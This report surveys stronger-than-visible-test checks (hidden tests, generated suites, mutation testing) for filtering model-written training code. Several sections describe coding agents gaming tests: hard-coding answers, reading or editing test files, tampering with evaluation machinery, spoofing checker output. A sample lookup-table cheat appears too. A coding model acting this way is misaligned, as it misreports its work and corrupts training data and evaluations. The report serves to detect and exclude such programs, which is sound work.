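# Checks stronger than visible tests for filtering the code a model is trained on

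## How model-written code is filtered by tests, and how a filter errs

Language models learn to program partly from code that language models wrote. A developer gathers programming problems, has a model write several programs for each, runs every program against a few tests, and trains a model on those that pass. People read very little of this code, so the tests are the main way to keep bad programs out. A few tests make a poor filter, because a program can pass three tests just by storing the three expected answers, and training then treats it the same as a real solution.

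Researchers use five main methods to check code more strictly than visible tests do. They run hidden tests, which the model that writes the code never sees. They use mutation testing, which plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many the tests catch. They generate large numbers of inputs and check the outputs against general rules or a trusted solution. They search the program's text for stubs and special cases. They also ask another language model to review the program. Each method accepts some bad programs and rejects some good ones.

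### The filtering loop

A *candidate* is a program sampled from a model as a possible training example, and a *gate* is the rule for deciding whether it enters the training set. *Visible tests* are tests the model can read or run while it writes. In *rejection sampling*, the developer samples many candidates per problem, keeps those that pass the gate, and trains a model further on them (*fine-tuning*).

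In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on the unusual task of writing a complete small game for Godot, an open-source game engine, from a one-paragraph brief.

1. Fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 reference projects.
2. For each training brief, sample eight candidates from that model.
3. Start each candidate in the engine without a display, and accept it only if the engine exits normally and reports no parsing, loading or resource error.
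4. Remove duplicates and keep at most two accepted candidates per brief.
5. Add these to the reference projects and fine-tune again, from the original base model, on the larger pool.
6. Sample from the new model and repeat.

Three rounds collected 67, 123 and 186 accepted projects. In the first round, the filter accepted 73 of 888 candidates. A laxer filter that only opened and closed each project would have accepted 887. Zhou and colleagues write that "the acceptance filter defines the next training distribution". Fine-tuning makes every accepted program more probable, token by token, without checking whether it should have been accepted.

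The filter also determines which problems the model is trained on. In a second experiment, the same group sampled eight candidates for each of 1,500 problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises. Only 527 problems had a candidate that passed every test, so the other 973 contributed nothing to that round.

In *distillation*, a teacher model, usually a stronger one, writes the candidate programs, and the developer fine-tunes a different model, the student, on them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a naive version, in which the student trains on everything the teacher produced, from one that first discards whatever fails the tests. The paper uses about 25,000 recorded runs of a coding agent, a model that reads files, executes commands and edits code over many steps. Only 39% of the runs ended in a patch that passed the tests.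 The training example for an agent is usually the whole run, so the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the final program.

A single round of distillation has no feedback: the student's mistakes do not shape the next batch, because the student does not write it. The teacher's habits do get through. In *Countdown-Code* (2026) the teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the researchers kept every run that passed the task's test, 15,599 in all. About 1.2% of these, a little under 190, had passed because o4-mini altered the checking code or made it return "True" outright. (Reinforcement learning uses tests too, but there the result becomes a reward for the model's latest attempts, and no stored training set stands in between.)

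### Passing without solving

*Test gaming* means passing the tests without solving the stated problem. The plainest case is the hard-coded answer, where the program compares its input with known test inputs and returns a stored output. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes between answers copied from the test file and answers copied from the worked example in the problem statement. Blocking access to the test file prevents only the first kind of copying, since any example in the statement works as a visible test.

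*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents solve competition problems inside a folder that also holds the test file and the script that runs the tests. One way of cheating it includes is a program that opens the test file when it runs and reads the answers from it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists a rarer trick, in which a function keeps memory between calls so that it can return different values for the same input. This lets it pass a test file that expects different outputs for the same input.

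*TestJack* (2026) describes stub branches, where the code implements the few entry points that the tests call, but other features that the specification requires (another mode, a command-line flag, an exported helper) are missing or raise a "not implemented" error. All the code that the tests run may be good, with the fault entirely in the parts they never reach.

A *heuristic solution* uses a real but incomplete method that happens to fit the tests. Gabor and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude Code running the Sonnet 4 model. The program tries every permutation for inputs up to three and prints 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably have the answer 0. On the 145 problems with sound tests, this agent wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7% of runs and hard-coded answers in only 2.1%. Most of the heuristic solutions failed the visible tests, however,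 and only the ones that passed, about 4% of all runs, would have entered a training set. The benchmark classifies these programs as misaligned behaviour short of reward hacking (its term for plain test gaming), and describes some as possibly a "best effort". The motive hardly matters for a training set, because the program does not solve the problem in general, even if its shortcut gives the right answer on many inputs.

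An agent with write access can also alter a test's expected answer, delete a test case, or rewrite the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes another method, spoofed output, in which a program prints text that a poorly written checker accepts as a correct result. Restoring the original test files before the final run undoes the edits but does not prevent spoofing.

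These behaviours are common enough to plan for. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an automated review of one model's attempts at software repair tasks found tampering with the test oracle (the source of the expected output a test checks against) in 3.69% of attempts, tampering with the evaluation machinery in 8.25%, and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. Attempts showing these behaviours passed less often than the overall 60%, which the team takes as a sign that its hardened environment had removed much of their advantage. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution, for instance from the web, were an exception. They made up 4.32% of the total, and 72% of them passed. A copied fix may well be correct, in which case the copying can be detected from a record of the run but not by inspecting the finished program.

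An ordinary bug doesn't count as gaming the tests. The labelling rules in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* exempt any normal implementation, "even if wrong or incomplete", and those in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* exempt an agent that merely reads the test file. This distinction makes sense for studying a model's conduct, but someone assembling training data wants to exclude buggy code as well as code that games the tests.

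### Two errors and three ratios

A gate makes a *false accept* when it lets in a wrong or test-gaming candidate, and a *false reject* when it throws out a correct and honest one. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, *recall* is the share of correct candidates that are accepted, and *yield* is the share of all sampled candidates that are accepted. Of these three, a developer can measure only yield without knowing which programs are correct, but yield alone is a poor guide to a gate's quality. The two Godot gates had yields of 8% and 99.9%, and the second was close to having no gate at all.

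Papers use "false positive" in two conflicting senses. In papers on tests, it means a wrong program that passes. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) define it that way in *HARDTESTGEN*, a system that writes tests for competition problems, and so do Zhou and colleagues. Papers on detecting gaming count an alarm as the positive result, so Gabor and colleagues use "false positive" for honest code that a detector flagged. A lower false-positive rate therefore means cleaner data in the first sense and fewer wasted programs in the second. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "false accept" and "false reject" from here on.

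False rejects often start with a defective test. One problem in EVILGENIE asks for any pair of integers that meets a condition. For the input 1, every pair (A, 1) with A positive is valid, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A correct program will almost certainly fail this test, while one that hard-codes the expected answer will pass. Gabor and colleagues found such faults in nine of their 154 problems. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of those nine, and on roughly one of the other 145. So a test that wrongly rejects correct programs can also lead to more hard-coded ones being accepted.

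Counting either error requires knowing which programs are correct, and the usual substitute for that knowledge is a larger test suite, which has its own defects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 programs that a weak suite had accepted and an extended suite had rejected. It first classed 69% as truly wrong, but the figure fell to 48% under stricter written criteria. In the remaining cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or expected a different output convention, or the program hit a resource limit. Published counts of false accepts are therefore somewhat suspect when nobody has inspected the programs.

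### How precision follows from the error rates

Let *s* be the share of candidates that are correct, *t* the share of correct candidates that the gate accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. "Wrong" here covers test gaming as well. Of N candidates, sN are correct and (1 − s)N are wrong. The gate accepts t·s·N of the former and f·(1 − s)·N of the latter. Precision is the correct part of what it accepted, and N cancels:

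precision = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f)

Recall is simply t, and yield is the denominator, s·t + (1 − s)·f.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and s = 0.10, so 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The visible tests accept every correct program (t = 1) and a tenth of the wrong ones (f = 0.10), which lets in 100 + 90 = 190 programs. A second filter then accepts 95% of the correct programs it receives and 20% of the wrong ones.

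| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 100 | 900 | – | – | – |
| After visible tests | 100 | 90 | 100/190 = 53% | 100% | 19% |
| After second gate | 95 | 18 | 95/113 = 84% | 95% | 11.3% |

If a model writes nine wrong programs for every correct one, tests that reject 90% of the wrong programs still leave a training set that is nearly half wrong. The assumed f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, is plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the original tests accepted 8.27% of wrong solutions on average, and adding generated tests reduced this to 2.11%.

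The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the gate, the odds of correct to wrong code are s : (1 − s), and the gate multiplies them by t/f, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. The visible tests multiply them by 10 and the second gate by 4.75, which gives about 5.3 to 1, or 84%. A gate that rejects 90% of both correct and wrong code has a ratio of 1, so it leaves precision unchanged and requires ten times as many samples to produce the same amount of data.

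A filter's precision depends as much on the share of candidates that were correct to begin with as on the tests. With the same visible tests, precision is 91% on an easy problem where half the candidates are correct, and 9% on a hard one where one in a hundred is. A cap on programs per problem lowers the precision of the combined pool. If 100 candidates are drawn for each of those two problems and every accepted program is kept, about 77% of the pool is correct, since the easy problem supplies most of it. If only one accepted program is kept from each, the expected precision is 50%. Caps are normal practice (Zhou and colleagues kept at most two per brief, and He and colleagues trained on one per question) and prevent easy problems from dominating the training set, but they also give a larger share of it to the problems on which the filter is least reliable.

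Adding tests can lower f and t but never raise them, since a program that already fails stays failed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the added tests rejected some solutions already known to be correct on 134 of 257 problems. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives the same formula for a single machine-written test and shows that a bad test both rejects more correct programs and accepts more wrong ones. Let p be the chance that the test's expected answer is right and r the chance that it exercises the faulty part of a wrong program. Then t = p and f = 1 − p·r. With p = 1 and r = 0.5, t is 1 and f is 0.5. If p drops to 0.8, t falls to 0.8 and f rises to 0.6. The formula assumes, for simplicity, that a wrong program fails only when a valid test exercises its fault.

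The second gate's f should be measured on wrong programs that have already passed the visible tests. The 20% applies to the 90 such programs here, which are the hard cases. Measuring f on all wrong candidates, many of which crash at once, would make the gate look more effective than it is. If the gate's test inputs resemble the visible ones, it will accept nearly all of the 90.

### One task and six candidates

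A small task illustrates the differences. A function receives a list of up to 100,000 integers and must return the length of the longest contiguous strictly increasing run, or 0 if the list is empty. For [4, 7, 9, 2, 3], the longest run is 4, 7, 9, so the answer is 3. All six functions below pass the three visible tests, which are [1,2,3] → 3, [3,1,2] → 2 and [5,4,3] → 1.

```python
def linear(a):
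    best = run = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(a):
        run = run + 1 if i and x > a[i-1] else 1
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

def guarded(a):
    if len(a) == 0:
        return 0
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        run = run + 1 if a[i] > a[i-1] else 1
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

def lookup(a):
    table = {(1,2,3): 3, (3,1,2): 2, (5,4,3): 1}
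    return table.get(tuple(a), 0)

def rise_counter(a):
    return 1 + sum(a[i] > a[i-1] for i in range(1, len(a)))

def non_strict(a):
    best = run = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(a):
        run = run + 1 if i and x >= a[i-1] else 1
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

def brute_force(a):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(a) + 1):
            if all(a[k] > a[k-1] for k in range(i + 1, j)):
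                best = max(best, j - i)
    return best
```

The first two are correct. The lookup table is test gaming. The rise counter is a heuristic solution. It counts every rise in the list, which gives the right answer as long as all the rises belong to one run. The non-strict version has an ordinary bug, `>=` instead of `>`, so it counts ties. The brute-force version always computes the right answer, but not in reasonable time. Two of the six are fit to train on, so the filter's precision is 33%.

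| Input | linear, guarded | lookup | rise_counter | non_strict | brute_force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [2,2] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| [1,2,1,2] | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, …, 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | no answer in time |

The visible tests all use lists of three distinct elements, which are too short to expose the rise counter's error. Two rises in separate runs need at least four elements, so the rise counter is correct on every non-empty list of three or fewer. Adding hundreds more three-element tests would not catch it. The lookup table fails on nearly all inputs outside the visible tests, but it is correct on the empty list because its default happens to be 0.

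The brute-force version checks every stretch of the list, about five billion of them when the list is at its maximum length. If a list of that length rises throughout, the program makes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. A filter needs both a long input and a time limit to catch such slowness. Gabor and colleagues allowed six seconds per test. Slowness is a common fault in model-written code. Among the wrong programs that He and colleagues collected from three language models, 30% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs by human contestants.

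The guarded version illustrates the opposite error, rejecting a correct program. Its first two lines compare the input with one particular value and return a constant, as a hard-coded answer does, so a detector that looks only at the shape of the code could reject it. But the problem statement specifies that constant, and the code below needs the guard because it starts counting at 1.

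## Hidden tests

A developer can get hidden tests by holding back part of an existing suite or by writing a new suite that is meant to be harder. Either way, the model has no answers to copy, but only a new suite can check for mistakes the old one missed.

### Holding tests back

Splitting an existing test suite into visible and held-out tests takes almost no effort and works well against lookup tables. In the running example, one held-out test with a new, non-empty list is enough to remove the lookup program.

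However, the split doesn't help catch real mistakes, because a candidate must still pass the same tests as if all of them had been visible. Suppose the original suite has 50 tests, each a list of three different numbers. The rise counter, the non-strict version and the brute-force version pass all 50, no matter how the developer divides them. The split removes only one of the four bad programs, raising precision from 33% to 40%.

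A single new test, [1,2,1,2] → 2, removes both the lookup table and the rise counter, raising precision to 50%. Removing the non-strict version requires a tie such as [2,2], and removing the brute-force version requires a long list and a time limit. With all three inputs, only the two correct programs are left. Each input catches a particular mistake, so somebody has to anticipate that mistake or write a generator that is likely to produce an input that exposes it.

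Researchers have known for some years that the public suites have large gaps of this kind. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early system for programming contests, introduced a collection of problems called CodeContests. An estimated 62% of the programs that passed its original tests were wrong. One reason was that Codeforces, a large contest site, does not show its longer tests in full, so a collection copied from the site lacks most of the big inputs. The AlphaCode team generated more tests by altering existing inputs, and dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests or only one distinct expected output. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%. For APPS, the older collection, He and colleagues put this share at 60%.

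The 4% does not describe the training part of CodeContests, because the team dropped weakly tested problems only from the validation and test parts. It also does not account for speed. According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests give right answers but are too slow for the tests that contest organisers wrote.

### How HARDTESTGEN writes a new suite

He and colleagues built HARDTESTGEN around a limit of language models. A model cannot reliably type out a valid graph with 100,000 nodes, but it can write a short function that builds one. The system therefore asks the model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) mostly for programs that generate inputs. It uses four kinds of input:

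- LLMGen inputs are small ones that the model writes directly, ten per problem and at most 300 characters each, in the style of the examples in the problem statement.
- RPGen inputs come from a function that draws random values within the stated ranges. The system runs it 20 times.
- SPGen inputs replace RPGen where the answers fall into a few categories, such as "Yes" and "No". The model writes one function per category, and the system runs each ten times. Purely random inputs might all have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would then pass.
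- HackGen inputs target specific errors. The model describes several flawed programs for the problem, works out where each would fail or run too long, and writes a function that produces such cases.

In one of the paper's case studies, which is close to the running example, the input is a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A candidate program from a 14-billion-parameter model tries every starting square and walks until the path rises. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly and passes the random tests. HackGen supplied a row that descends all the way, where the walks add up to about five billion steps, and the program ran out of time. Exposing a slow program may therefore require an input with a particular shape as well as a large size.

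The system then discards invalid inputs, since a correct program may crash or print nonsense when an input breaks the problem's rules. The model writes a validator, a function that checks each input against the stated limits. The instructions single out the phrase "It's guaranteed that" because it introduces a condition the validator should check. They also let the validator skip a condition that would take too long to verify, so some invalid inputs may get through.

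The system gets the expected outputs by running up to eight programs written by human contestants, which serve as oracles. If two agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs with an agreed output and drops the rest. This protects against a faulty oracle, but not against two with the same fault.

Comparing outputs character by character would reject many correct programs. One AtCoder problem requires the quotient of two integers to within 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimals failed the tests in TACO, another large public collection, because its output did not match the stored string. For 25.4% of the problems, the model writes a special checker that applies the problem's rule, for instance by allowing a tolerance, ignoring the order of a list or accepting any valid answer.

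The process cost about $0.23 per problem in API fees and produced a test suite for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems attempted. The most common cause of failure, affecting 6.6% of problems, was that all the supposedly correct human programs were wrong. In another 5.9%, no output survived the agreement check, and in 3.7% the model produced no valid input.

Problems that a model invented have no human solutions. For these, He and colleagues tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a slow exhaustive search to serve as the oracle. This is often easier than writing an efficient solution, but it restricts the oracle to small inputs. The test suite therefore has ten small, tricky inputs and one of maximum size. A candidate passes the maximum-size test if it prints anything before the time limit. On 165 AtCoder problems, this suite accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder, a method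 in which a model writes inputs and expected outputs together. Both rejected between 2% and 3% of correct programs.

### Precision and recall of the new suites

To evaluate the main system, He and colleagues took 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces and sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models. They ran the AtCoder programs on the official tests and submitted a sample of the Codeforces programs to the site's own judge. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. HARDTESTS refers to the finished test suites, and difficulty rises from level 1, for beginners.

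| Tests | Precision, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and up | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96% | 76% | 54% | 18% | 61% | 79% |
| CodeContests | 93% | 64% | 39% | 11% | 52% | 86% |
| HARDTESTS, LLMGen only | 88% | 44% | 29% | 8% | 42% | 92% |
| HARDTESTS, LLMGen with RPGen or SPGen | 95% | 53% | 63% | 48% | 65% | 92% |
| HARDTESTS, all inputs | 95% | 95% | 71% | 56% | 79% | 92% |

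The averages weight the four difficulty levels equally. A real training pool may have a different mix of levels, so its precision could be well above or below 79%.

Small inputs written directly by the model filter code poorly, and do worse than either older collection at every difficulty level. Adding the RPGen or SPGen inputs raises average precision by 22 points, and adding HackGen raises it by another 15. On the hardest problems, RPGen and SPGen raise precision from 8% to 48%, and HackGen brings it to 56%. On level 2, precision rises from 53% to 95%, and nearly all of that improvement comes from HackGen. A poster by He and colleagues calls HackGen "the missing piece", which fits level 2 but overstates its contribution on the hardest problems.

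The figures for the hardest problems probably rest on very few correct programs. The recall values are 90%, 95% and 100%, which is consistent with about 20 correct programs, and 19 correct out of 34 accepted gives exactly the 55.88% precision reported for HARDTESTS. If so, HARDTESTS accepted about 15 wrong programs, TACO about 83 and CodeContests about 165. The difference in precision is large despite the small sample, but the sample is too small to estimate recall reliably. Even with the best of these suites, nearly half of the programs accepted from a 7B model on hard problems would be wrong.

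Recall is lowest at level 3, where the full suite accepts only 75% of the 7B model's correct programs. Most of the loss is on Codeforces problems, where recall is 56%, compared with 88% on AtCoder. TACO and CodeContests reject even more correct programs at this level. HackGen inputs account for little of the full suite's loss, because the small LLMGen inputs alone reject almost as many correct programs. More likely causes are wrong expected outputs or checkers that reject valid answers. Harsh inputs sometimes cause false rejections too. On one tree problem, a large input made a correct program exceed the time limit, and He and colleagues suggest using slightly smaller inputs or matching the speed of the original judge.

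The advantage of the new suites depends on who wrote the candidate programs. For programs by GPT-4o, average precision is 93% with HARDTESTS and 88% with TACO. For programs by human contestants, TACO has slightly higher precision, 81% against 79%, but it rejects almost a fifth of the correct programs, while HARDTESTS rejects only 7%. Weaker models write more programs that give the right output but run too slowly, and the large inputs are best at catching those.

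The sampling may exaggerate the gaps on Codeforces. The researchers submitted half of the programs for problems on which the three suites disagreed, but only 5% for problems on which they agreed, so disputed programs are overrepresented among the labels. The suites rank in the same order on AtCoder, where the researchers could run every program, with average precision of 85% for HARDTESTS, 71% for TACO and 56% for tests made by the CodeContests method.

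Using a better model to generate the tests also improves them. On the hardest problems in a set of 500 from AtCoder, precision was 84% when GPT-4o wrote the tests, 93% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 77% with the open-weight Qwen3-Coder.

### CodeContests+ and Themis

Other groups have developed much the same design. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests for 11,690 CodeContests problems with two language-model agents. One agent writes a program that generates test inputs, along with about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases. The other writes a validator that reports which rule an input breaks, so the first agent can correct its generator.

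Invalid inputs were a serious fault in the original collection. For example, a problem may ask for an ordering of tasks and promise that no tasks depend on each other in a circle. Randomly altering an input can easily create a circle, which leaves the problem with no right answer. *CodeHacker* (2026) checked 2,000 of these problems with its own validator and found that only about 71% of the CodeContests inputs were valid. Validators can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues test each one on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which exposes validators that reject valid data, but they cannot automatically detect a rule that the validator's author overlooked.

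CodeContests+ evaluated its tests on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. At any given accuracy threshold, about twice as many problems qualified in CodeContests+ as in CodeContests. Much of the improvement was in recall.

Running the same generators more often does not bring the same benefit. In a comparison by *CodeContests-O* (2026), the original CodeContests tests rejected 81.5% of wrong programs and enlarged versions of CodeContests+ rejected up to 89.4%, but the extra tests also rejected more correct programs. *CodeContests-O* instead revises its tests over several rounds of feedback, and its suite rejects 90.9% of wrong programs and accepts 89.4% of correct ones. Even so, if one in ten candidates were correct, only 52% of the programs that passed would be correct.

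Human experts can do better on a small scale. The benchmark *AetherCode* (2025) combines generated tests with expert curation, and its tests classify every collected solution correctly. A new model may still make mistakes that none of those solutions contain, which the tests might not catch.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) also have a model write a validator and a generator, here with separate functions for basic, corner and complex cases. A trusted solution supplies the expected outputs. They then cut each suite to about a fifth of its size, around 20 tests. To do this, they have models of different sizes write wrong solutions, imitating programmers of different skill levels, and keep the tests that expose these solutions, along with some of the longest and shortest inputs.

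When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators, the full suites caught 95.6% of wrong solutions and the reduced suites caught 94.7%. TACO's original tests caught 89.3%. The full suites therefore let through 4.4% of wrong solutions, compared with 10.7% for TACO's tests. If one candidate in ten is correct and every correct one passes, using the full suites instead of TACO's tests raises the share of passing solutions that are correct from 51% to 72%.

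These figures probably overstate how well the reduced suites perform, because the wrong solutions used for scoring came from the same procedure as those used to choose the tests. The detection rate also ignores false rejects, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100%. The evaluation by He et al. is more informative because it reports both kinds of error and takes its verdicts from the original judges.

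### Repository tasks

A contest problem states exactly which outputs are right, but a task from a real software project rarely does. Collections such as SWE-Gym build tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes. The candidate is a patch, a set of edits to the project's code. The hidden tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue, and their fix serves as the reference solution.

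Such collections usually accept a task after checking only that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. Other correct patches may still fail these tests, and incorrect ones may pass.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym for both errors in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every assertion (a single check within a test) that a fix must pass and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, coding agents wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses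 and debated the case. This process cleared 171 of 374 tasks.

Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 were judged to have a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. Running the rejected fix proves that the test rejects it, but whether the fix is correct is a judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, they agreed that the issue and the code didn't specify the detail being tested, so the true share of faulty tasks may be somewhat below 55%.

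About half of the faulty tasks include tests for behaviour that isn't part of the issue. Unstated interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth, and a task can have several faults. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue states that removing a non-existent permission should raise a certain error. The hidden test also checks for the exact message, "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue doesn't mention. A 9-billion-parameter model failed the task in all eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the issue, it succeeded in seven of eight.

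Some cases are hard to settle. An issue for MONAI, a medical-imaging library, describes a function that adds an unwanted dimension to arrays with no dimensions, and uses the integer 2 to illustrate the cause. The hidden test also passes the function a plain integer. One model's assessment was that the issue concerns only arrays, and the other's was that a fix which leaves integers broken has not dealt with the cause.

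False rejects are so common here because the issue leaves many details of a correct patch unspecified, and a test written for one patch may require that patch's choice for any of them. Each required detail multiplies recall by q, the probability that a correct patch matches it. If the tests require two independent details and q is 1/5 for each, they accept only 4% of correct patches. This doesn't happen in contest problems as long as the checker accepts every valid answer, because the tests check only the output, which the problem statement defines.

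If matching the detail is unrelated to correctness, the requirement removes correct and wrong patches at the same rate. Then t and f shrink by the same factor, and the developer loses data but not precision. But a patch may match because the model has memorised the original code. One issue for pandas, a data-analysis library, calls for a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but does not give the wording. The hidden test requires the pandas developers' wording. In one batch of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original wording, while four others failed only because of that test. A model is unlikely to compose that message by chance, so it had probably memorised the pandas source code, and filtering with such a test selects patches for recall of the original project.

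After removing or repairing tests that reject correct fixes, the audit also looked for wrong patches that pass. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches by the 9-billion-parameter model, 26.1% were classed as wrong because both auditing models judged them incorrect and a script confirmed it by giving the same output on the old code and the reference fix but a different one on the candidate. Such a script can detect only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. Both models judged 36.6% of the patches correct. The remaining 37.3% were undetermined, including 172 patches that both models called wrong but no script confirmed. If the confirmed errors are real, the tests' precision, meaning the share of passing patches that are correct, is between 37% and 74%, although developers often treat such tests as ground truth. In the human check of 15 patches confirmed as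 wrong, one researcher judged 10 incorrect and the other judged 12 incorrect.

Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts into new hidden tests and found it hard to cover much ground. They kept a test only if it accepted some other passing patch besides the reference fix, to make sure that it did not simply demand the reference fix. On many tasks every other passing patch was wrong, so nothing could vouch for a new test. They ended up with 493 tests on 143 tasks. On passing patches from later training runs, these caught about 25% of the confirmed false accepts, and another 52% belonged to tasks that had no new tests. (The effect of the audit on trained models comes later, with the other training results.)

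Stronger tests gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks screened by people. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked coding agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

The system first has a language model write extra tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It then looks for tests that depend too closely on the reference fix, such as those with hard-coded error messages, and has the model loosen them. Next it traces which lines of code the fix affects and adds tests for any of those lines that the tests don't run. The last stage uses deliberately faulty patches, a technique from mutation testing. The system strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks,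 compared with 2% for an earlier method, UTBoost. The rate was similar on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, so a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests.

Not every rejected patch is clearly wrong. In one task from Django, a web framework, the reference fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a text password. The new test also uses other types, and 25 patches without the conversion fail it. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords of other types, so an auditor applying Zhang and colleagues' standard might say the new test goes beyond the issue. The loosening step reduces the risk of rejecting correct patches but doesn't remove it, so the 19.8% estimate of false accepts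 may include some false rejects.

### Cost

Hidden tests require writing a suite once per problem and running it on every candidate. At $0.23 per problem, writing suites for the 26,600 problems in HARDTESTS costs about $6,100. Running them takes little computing power. A suite has 39 tests on average, and He and colleagues measured 5.1 seconds of processor time per candidate, with testing stopped at the first failure. Eight candidates for each of the 26,600 problems would need about 300 processor-hours. Correct programs take the most time because they go through every test.

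A developer can save time by using fewer tests if they are chosen carefully. He et al. removed 60% of their tests at random and lost 5.9 points of precision. *Themis* removed about 80% and lost less than one point of error detection, although precision and error detection are different measures. Wang et al. do not set a fixed number of tests. Their smallest set averages 25 tests per problem and their largest 98, and a developer can generate more.

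Repository tasks are more expensive. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, or $2,600 for 2,001 tasks, not counting GPT's agent runs. That paid for checking existing tests. Skipping the witnesses would save much of this. A single reading by Claude agreed with the final verdict on 91% of the tasks, and one by GPT on 95%.

These figures may leave out the largest expense, which is obtaining solutions to use as the oracle. HARDTESTGEN depends on solutions that people had already written, and 68% of the contest problems in its sources came with at least one. A developer who invents new problems, or takes them from private code, has to get an oracle another way.

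### Leaks and guesses

Hidden tests lose their value if the model can find the answers elsewhere. A repository's version history may contain the later commit that fixed the issue, so Zhang and colleagues cut off the history at each task's starting point. The issue itself may also contain the solution. They marked 53 of their released tasks because the issue gives the full fix or the tests seem unrelated to the issue, and they offer a stricter set that excludes those tasks.

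Tests can also be public without being part of the task. AtCoder used to publish its official tests, and a partial copy is still on GitHub, where He and colleagues found it. A model trained on such a copy could reproduce the expected answers even if the developer keeps them hidden. Newly generated inputs are safer, at least until somebody publishes them.

A program can sometimes pass by guessing. If every expected output is "No", a program that prints "No" passes without reading its input. CodeContests required at least two different expected outputs per problem, which gives minimal protection against this, and SPGen's use of separate inputs for each answer works better.

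A further problem arises in rejection sampling when the same suite filters every round. A wrong program that the suite fails to catch passes each time, and fine-tuning makes programs like it more common. This can happen even if no test leaks, because the decisions to accept or reject programs give the model information about the tests. The generators in CodeContests+ partly address this. Changing the random seed produces new inputs from the same command, so a developer can use different tests in each round and still reproduce them later. New seeds help when the old inputs missed a fault by chance, but if the generator never produces a tie, the non-strict program will pass with any seed.

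## Mutation testing as a check on the tests

Mutation testing finds gaps in a test suite before the suite is used to filter candidates, which a developer cannot do by watching candidates pass. The developer puts one small fault in a correct program and runs the tests. If every test still passes, a candidate with the same fault would pass too.

Mutation testing grades the test suite, not any candidate. The grade changes the training set only if the developer drops problems with weak suites, or adds tests and runs the candidates on the stronger suites.

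### From mutants to a score

1. Take a reference solution that passes the whole suite.
2. Make copies of it, each with one small change. These are the mutants. Rule-based tools make fixed substitutions, such as `-` for `+`, but a language model can also write the changes.
3. Discard duplicates and mutants that do not run.
4. Run the suite on each remaining mutant. If any test fails, the suite *kills* the mutant. Otherwise the mutant *survives*.

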